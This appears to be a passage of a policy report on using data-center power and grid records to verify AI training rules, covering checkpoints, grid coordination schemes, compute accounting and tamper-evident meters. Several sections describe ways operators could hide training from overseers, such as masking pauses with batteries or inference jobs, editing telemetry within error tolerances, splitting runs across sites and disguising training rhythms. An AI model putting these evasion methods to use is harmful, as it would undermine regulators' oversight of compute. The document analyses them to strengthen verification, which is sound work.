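Batteries can also hide a pause by charging while the chips are idle. To absorb 150 megawatts for a 30-second checkpoint, the campus would need 1.25 megawatt-hours of free storage and a battery that can charge at the full 150 megawatts. A ten-minute restart would need 25 megawatt-hours, and a full day without training would need 3,600. A large battery could plausibly hide checkpoints and some restarts, but it could hide the end of a run only briefly.

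#### Several tenants

Kimpson and colleagues note that a data center rarely runs one job at a time. Suppose two companies each rented half of the campus's training chips. If one company's run ended, the site's load would fall from 300 megawatts to 225. It would fall by the same amount if a single company were using all the chips and stopped half its work. If one tenant started a run just as the other's ended, the total would stay the same.

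Whole-facility power may depend more on scheduling than on any single job. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) attributes a facility's larger, slower swings in power to scheduling. Vercellino and colleagues simulated a 10-megawatt site that ran about 10,000 training and fine-tuning jobs a day. At an average occupancy of 80 percent, its median power was 7.00 megawatts and its highest was 7.32. Its power was nearly constant for much of the year, although jobs were continually starting and ending.

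#### Other jobs filling the gap

A company can hide a pause in training even without other tenants. Ma and colleagues simulated a 50-megawatt data center on its own small grid. The data center's software predicted when a checkpoint would begin and started extra inference jobs up to five seconds beforehand. It then sized new jobs to replace the missing power, and stopped some of them when training resumed. In one test, this kept the site close to 50 megawatts when training power dropped by 1.5 megawatts.

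Running inference on spare chips when training pauses was meant to keep the grid's frequency steady, but it would also remove most checkpoints from a power record. The software had to cut off 3.5 to 4.8 percent of inference requests when training resumed. It also ran short of chips when the power drops reached about 3 megawatts, even with more than 16,000 available. At that ratio, filling a 150-megawatt gap would take more than 800,000 chips with spare capacity. The campus has far fewer, so it could not hide a full stop this way.

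An operator could hide the end of a training run by starting another one soon after. If the next run were ready, the campus might spend only ten minutes at 150 megawatts before returning to 300. An outsider would see two low readings in the five-minute load record, the same as after a crash.

### Details that a clear record leaves out

Even if an analyst could rule out all these explanations and knew that the campus's 200 megawatts of flexible computing had run steadily for 90 days, the work could still be batch inference, which does not have to follow people's daily habits. Vercellino and colleagues found that batch inference levelled off at about 2.8 kilowatts per machine, while the highest power in their 16-machine image-training test was about 3 kilowatts per machine. Differences in hardware or cooling could easily account for that gap.

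A daily rhythm is not a reliable sign of inference either. In the simulations, power at an inference site rose in the morning and fell at night, but power at the training site also tended to rise during the day because people submitted more jobs then. Both patterns faded as the sites filled up.

*AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) notes that companies commonly build a site for either training or inference. Knowing a site's intended use may therefore help more in interpreting its load record than another month of power readings.

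Even if the work is training, the number of runs remains uncertain. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) models a training site as a nearly flat hourly load, which it treats as equally consistent with one run on every machine and with a well-scheduled mixture of jobs. The campus could have spent 90 days training one model or 30 days training each of three. Either way, training would use 432,000 megawatt-hours, but the single model might cross a legal computing threshold that the three smaller ones would not.

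An overseer with only one site's load record could make the opposite error and underestimate the computation used to train a model. Meta's test spread one run across four buildings, and a company could also split a run between sites with separate meters.

A low reading is easier to interpret. If the campus stayed at 150 megawatts for a month, and the overseer could rule out power from generators and batteries, the campus could not have been running its usual 200-megawatt training job alongside its normal inference, though it could have been running a smaller one.

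A power record cannot show which model a company is training. If the campus stopped for an hour and then returned to 300 megawatts, the company might have resumed the same run from a checkpoint, begun a new model, or started fine-tuning the one it had just finished. An overseer would need the company's job records or access to the computers to tell these apart.

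## Proposals to limit the data shared with grids or to use it for oversight

Grid operators could plan better if they knew when training runs were going to pause, but AI companies prefer to keep details of their work private. Engineers have proposed a way for the two sides to coordinate without sharing those details. Researchers who study AI regulation, however, want to use power data to check whether companies are following the rules. These aims can conflict because a company may be less open with its grid operator if a regulator can use the same information against it.

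### Coordinating with the grid without sharing job details

*Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Power Grids and AI Data Centers*, by Ziang Liu and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong, proposes that each side send the other a single message about the next day. Earlier methods split the planning calculation between the two sides, which exchanged partial results over many rounds. Liu and colleagues argue that this requires too much communication and an unpredictable number of rounds.

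The scheme has three phases:

1. The grid operator calculates a set of power trajectories that the grid could safely supply. Each trajectory gives a consumption level for every AI data center in every 15-minute period of the day.
2. The data-center company chooses one of these trajectories, or a weighted average of several, and plans its work to fit. It sends back its planned power use, along with the windows in which checkpoints may occur and the size of the drop to expect.
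3. The grid operator schedules generators and reserves that can cope with a checkpoint at any point in its window, and with errors in the forecast for wind power.

The grid operator sends whole trajectories because a separate limit for each site would not be enough. Suppose one company runs two 300-megawatt campuses on a power line that can carry 450 megawatts. Either campus can run at full power, but not both at once. The grid operator could send one trajectory with the campuses at 300 and 150 megawatts, and another with them at 150 and 300. The company could then choose the average, 225 megawatts each, without learning anything else about the line, because any average of safe trajectories is also safe in the scheme's grid model.

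The example has to involve a single company because the scheme assumes that one company plans the work of all the data centers. Two competitors on the same line would have to show each other their plans, unless the grid operator first divided the capacity between them.

The size of the drop in a checkpoint alert is:

*Expected drop = planned power of the training cluster × (1 − share of power it keeps during a checkpoint)*

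If the invented campus plans to use 200 megawatts for training and still uses two-thirds of that during a checkpoint, the expected drop is about 67 megawatts. If the company plans the checkpoint for 2 p.m., give or take half an hour, it would tell the grid operator to expect the drop in one of the five 15-minute periods that start between 1:30 and 2:30.

#### Tests on two simulated grids

The researchers first tested the scheme on a standard model of a small grid with 14 connection points, or buses. They added a 300-megawatt training site and two 50-megawatt inference sites. To stay within the safe trajectories, the company had to use 2.6 percent less energy over the day, mostly by slowing its chips from late morning to mid-afternoon, when wind power was low. Training provided 84 percent of the reduction, because inference for waiting users could not slow down.

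They then simulated 100 versions of the day with different wind conditions and checkpoint times, and repeated the exercise on a modified model of New York's grid. The table compares four ways of planning.

| Information the grid operator planned with | 14-bus grid: days without power cuts | New York grid: average renewable energy wasted |
|---|---|---|
| Power plan and checkpoint windows | 100 of 100 | 8 MWh |
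| Power plan and one fixed time for each checkpoint | 11 of 100 | 4 MWh |
| Power plan, with checkpoints ignored | 92 of 100 | 501 MWh |
| Neither | 0 of 100 | 431 MWh |

On the small grid, planning for the wrong checkpoint time was much worse than ignoring checkpoints, because the operator held its reserves ready for the wrong moment. A truthful range of times was more useful than a precise but wrong time.

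Results from the small grid probably overstate the benefit of coordination, because its lines could not carry enough power to the training site when wind power was low. The New York model had about 42 gigawatts of generation for a peak demand of 32, and none of the four methods led to power cuts. In that model, the full scheme wasted far less renewable energy than planning without information from the company, but it lowered the average operating cost by only about 0.5 percent.

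The tests also assume that saving a checkpoint takes 15 to 30 minutes, which seems too long given how often large runs save their work. The average drop on the small grid was about 59 megawatts. If a drop of that size lasted one minute, it would lower a 15-minute average by only about 4 megawatts, and advance warning would probably be much less useful to a grid operator that plans in 15-minute periods.

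#### What checkpoint alerts reveal

The scheme keeps the company's models, software and individual jobs private. However, it produces checkpoint alerts only for pre-training, so the grid operator can infer from each alert, a day ahead, that the company expects to be training a model at a particular site. ERCOT's standard fields don't give it information this specific.

A series of alerts would show how often the company saved its work. If the alerts stopped, the run might have ended, or the company might have switched to a method that saves the model without pausing. The size of the drop would also give some indication of the cluster's size. Liu and colleagues limit what the two sides exchange but do not measure how much a grid operator could infer from it.

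A company could reveal less by reporting possible drops in power demand without giving the cause. A 67-megawatt drop affects the grid the same way whether it comes from a checkpoint or an equipment test. But if the company reported a drop of the same size every few hours, the grid operator could easily guess the reason. False alerts would hide the pattern, but they would also make the operator prepare for drops that never came.

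### Power monitoring in proposals to verify AI rules

#### Finding hidden data centers

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for international AI agreements. Five would monitor power consumption to find data centers that a country had not declared. Investigators would search utility records for customers whose demand is high and nearly constant day and night.

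Using grid data for oversight works best for large sites. About 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draw 10 megawatts, which a utility would certainly notice, but a smelter, paper mill or bitcoin mine can have a similar load. A site with 1,000 chips could be mistaken for a large hospital or a cold-storage warehouse, and one with 100 chips would be indistinguishable from millions of ordinary businesses.

The search also depends on the local utility's cooperation, which is unlikely if the country's government is helping to hide the site. A data center that generates its own power would not appear in the utility's records. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, while 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts. A government could therefore plausibly power a very large cluster without connecting it to the grid.

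Koopmanschap and Barten still think power monitoring is useful alongside satellite images, because the two methods fail in different ways. A data center that looks like a warehouse from above may use far more electricity than a warehouse.

Demand response records add little to this search, because a company that joins a program has already told the grid operator where its site is. They are more relevant to checking sites an overseer already knows about.

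#### Checking known data centers

Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing a site's actual power use with the amount its declared chips should need. For example, 50,000 declared H100s should draw about 65 megawatts, so a reading of 100 megawatts would suggest undeclared equipment. A mixture of old and new chips would make the expected figure less certain.

Power data would be more conclusive if a country had agreed to switch a data center off, because the overseer would not need to tell training from inference. A reading near zero would be strong evidence that the chips were idle, as long as inspectors had also checked for generators.

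If the site is allowed to keep running, the overseer needs to know what its chips are doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose "compute accounting", in which an overseer checks whether a company's declared jobs explain all the time its chips were busy. One version uses this formula:

*Chip-hours explained = operations in declared jobs ÷ (maximum operations per chip-hour × utilization)*

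A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour, and utilization is the share of a chip's maximum speed that a job achieves. The hypothetical campus has roughly 150,000 training chips, which could provide 324 million chip-hours in 90 days. Suppose the company honestly declares all its jobs, which achieved 40 percent utilization. If the overseer assumes 50 percent, the declared jobs will account for only about 259 million chip-hours, and the remaining fifth will look suspicious.

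Underestimating utilization could instead hide a violation. If the overseer assumes 40 percent and the company achieves 50, the company could use a fifth of its chips' time for an undeclared run and still appear to account for all of it. Baker and colleagues recommend assuming the highest utilization achievable in practice, and helping honest companies reach it if necessary.

A few standard electricity meters could probably measure a whole data center's power use, but the overseer would have to subtract the power used by cooling and other equipment, which adds error. Precise readings from individual chips might require redesigning the servers and adding thousands of devices.

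Baker and colleagues also consider using power to classify work as training or inference, but find this too coarse for rules that prohibit only certain kinds of AI development. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates power monitoring as ready for rough detection of large runs, but notes that climate simulations and financial modeling can look similar. It cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but these used data on network traffic and chip usage as well as power.

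An overseer could improve a classifier by recording the site's power while inspectors confirmed that only permitted jobs were running. Scher and Thiergart suggest this approach, and Kimpson tested a similar one on a single chip. It has a serious weakness, because if the company secretly trains a model during the recording, the classifier may treat training as normal and never raise an alarm. A grid operator's old power records have the same problem, because no inspector confirmed what the site was running at the time.

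#### How the legal threshold affects the value of power data

Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would ban training above a computation limit, which ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The table shows how long two sites with H100 chips would take to reach these limits if each chip drew 1.3 kilowatts and completed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its maximum.

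| Limit on operations | Invented campus, 200 MW of training | Small site, 2 MW of training |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 4.5 hours | 19 days |
| 10^25 | 45 hours | 188 days |
| 10^27 | 188 days | 51 years |

At the highest limit, an overseer could misjudge the start or end of a run by several hours without much effect on the estimate, so five-minute power records would be more than precise enough. At the lowest limit, the campus could complete a banned run in an afternoon, and the overseer might mistake it for an ordinary job. A 2-megawatt site, too small for most large-load programs, could complete such a run in less than three weeks.

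Newer chips would reach the limits sooner. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing a chip can do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a cluster that needs 130 megawatts today could be replaced in three years by one that needs about 32.

### The case for using program records

Demand response programs already keep records, whereas most technical methods for verifying compliance with AI rules still need years of development. An overseer could use these records to study months of past activity at a site without installing anything. The readings are timestamped, and for a load under continuous dispatch, the instructions show which reductions the grid operator requested. The overseer would then not have to investigate every drop in power as a possible end to a training run.

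The case is stronger for provisional controllable loads. They must send telemetry and follow dispatch instructions to receive power the grid cannot yet guarantee, so a company cannot keep the power if it withholds the data.

Grid rules are also becoming more demanding. Mughees and colleagues find that several jurisdictions are starting to treat large computing loads as "modeled, controllable, and auditable grid participants". But the operating rules they recommend cover telemetry at the grid connection, responses to curtailment, ramp limits and a gradual return to full power. A grid operator could audit all of these without knowing what the computers were doing.

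#### Trusting the company's own telemetry

A company that owns a controllable load appoints the scheduling entity that sends the load's readings to ERCOT. This may be acceptable for running a power market, where the company has little reason to lie about when it trains models, but it is less acceptable if the readings could show that the company broke the law.

One way to detect false telemetry is to compare it with the settlement meter, which measures energy for billing and normally belongs to the utility. If the campus reported a steady 300 megawatts for 15 minutes, the meter should record 75 megawatt-hours. If training had stopped and the campus was using 150 megawatts, the meter would record 37.5 megawatt-hours, revealing that the report was false.

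Shorter events would be easier to hide. Suppose the company removed a pause from its telemetry during which the load had fallen by 150 megawatts:

| Length of the hidden pause (invented) | Energy missing from the settlement meter | Share of the reported 75 MWh |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 1.25 MWh | 1.7% |
| 3 minutes | 7.5 MWh | 10% |
| 15 minutes | 37.5 MWh | 50% |

ERCOT allows telemetry errors of up to 3 percent, so the company could probably delete a short checkpoint from its telemetry without anyone noticing. It could not hide the end of a run this way, but it could move a three-minute pause to a different point in the same 15 minutes, because the total energy would not change.

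Neither record would include power from an unmetered generator or a second cable, so Baker and colleagues expect that inspectors may need to visit the site to look for both.

#### A meter that the overseer owns

Kimpson and colleagues propose a tamper-evident meter that an overseer could clamp onto the site's supply cable instead of relying on the company's telemetry. A fast enough meter could also detect the training cycle.

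Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight ways for a company to disguise training from such a meter. Only one defeated their detector. It made the training rhythm irregular by drastically varying the amount of work in each cycle. In its strongest form, this hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the detector still caught at least 87 percent of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent.

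In small training experiments, the disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more computation to reach the same level of performance. It is uncertain how well this range applies to the largest runs, and the experiments did not cover some other options, such as large batteries or training without synchronizing the chips.

The company would need assurance that the meters were not being used to spy on it. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on a simple, open design and that the company be allowed to inspect a random sample of the meters. Overseers could read the meters at the site under the company's supervision, much as nuclear inspectors check their equipment.

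A dedicated meter would solve more of the trust problem than comparing existing records, but it would lack their main advantage of requiring no installation. It also would not record dispatch instructions, so an overseer might still want the grid operator's records to explain why a site's power fell.

#### Losing members of voluntary programs

Most demand response programs are voluntary. If joining one made a company easier to investigate, some companies might stay out, and the grid would lose flexibility it needs. Companies that planned to break the rules would be among the most likely to stay out, so the records would mostly cover companies that were complying.

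There is little direct evidence on how many companies would leave. ERCOT already publishes controllable loads' records, with their names, after 60 days, and some bitcoin miners registered anyway. Many others did not, but there appears to be no study of whether publication was a reason. Indiana's utility commission was not persuaded that disclosing the terms of Google's contract would discourage similar deals.

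Companies that depend on a program for their grid connection have a strong reason to stay in it. The invented campus, for example, would lose the grid power it needs for training if it left the provisional category early. That reason would disappear once the grid could serve the whole site and the company was free to leave.

Lawmakers could instead require the same data from every large load, whether or not it takes part in demand response. A company could then not avoid oversight by leaving a program. But this would take new legislation, and grid operators would have to collect data from many sites that do not report it now.

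Companies might also object less if the overseer received less information. Baker and colleagues describe a range of options for auditors, from full access to intermediate results down to a single yes or no on whether a company complied. For example, an overseer could ask ERCOT only whether the campus had used more than 400,000 megawatt-hours in 90 days. ERCOT could answer without sharing any five-minute readings, though the answer would not show whether the energy went to one training run or several.

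#### Using reliability data for another purpose

Companies supply this data so that grid operators can keep the power on, and using it to enforce AI rules could make it less accurate. A company might widen its checkpoint windows to hide its schedule, or deliberately report wrong times. In the 14-bus simulation, planning for the wrong times led to power cuts on 89 days out of 100, compared with 8 when the grid operator ignored checkpoints. The effect on a real grid would probably be smaller, but the company's secrecy would still cause some harm to the grid's customers.

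It is also unclear whether a grid operator could legally give confidential data to an AI regulator, since the confidentiality rules in Texas, Minnesota and Indiana mainly cover disclosure to the public.

Reliability data may also fall short of the standard of proof that a regulator needs. A grid operator can tolerate a missing reading if the system stays in balance, but the same gap could leave a regulator unable to tell when a run ended. ERCOT's published files once had a month of blank dispatch instructions for controllable loads. A regulator could reasonably use such records to decide which sites to question, but would want stronger evidence before imposing a penalty.

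#### Partial coverage

Program records cover only the sites that take part, so a company could do its most sensitive training elsewhere. It could also divide a run among several sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 chips split among 20 data centers. Each center would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Even if splitting the run made it 30 percent more expensive, a government trying to evade an agreement could afford it.

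Overseers also lack a complete list of sites to start from. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, a research group that used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate large AI data centers. The sites it identified held about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI could identify the owners of many more chips but not the buildings that housed them.

For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips, starting at the fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced ones. An overseer who knew that a company had bought 150,000 chips could ask where they were. If the company said they were all at a campus registered with ERCOT, the campus's power records would help test the claim. A load that never rose above 100 megawatts would suggest that many of the chips were switched off or somewhere else.
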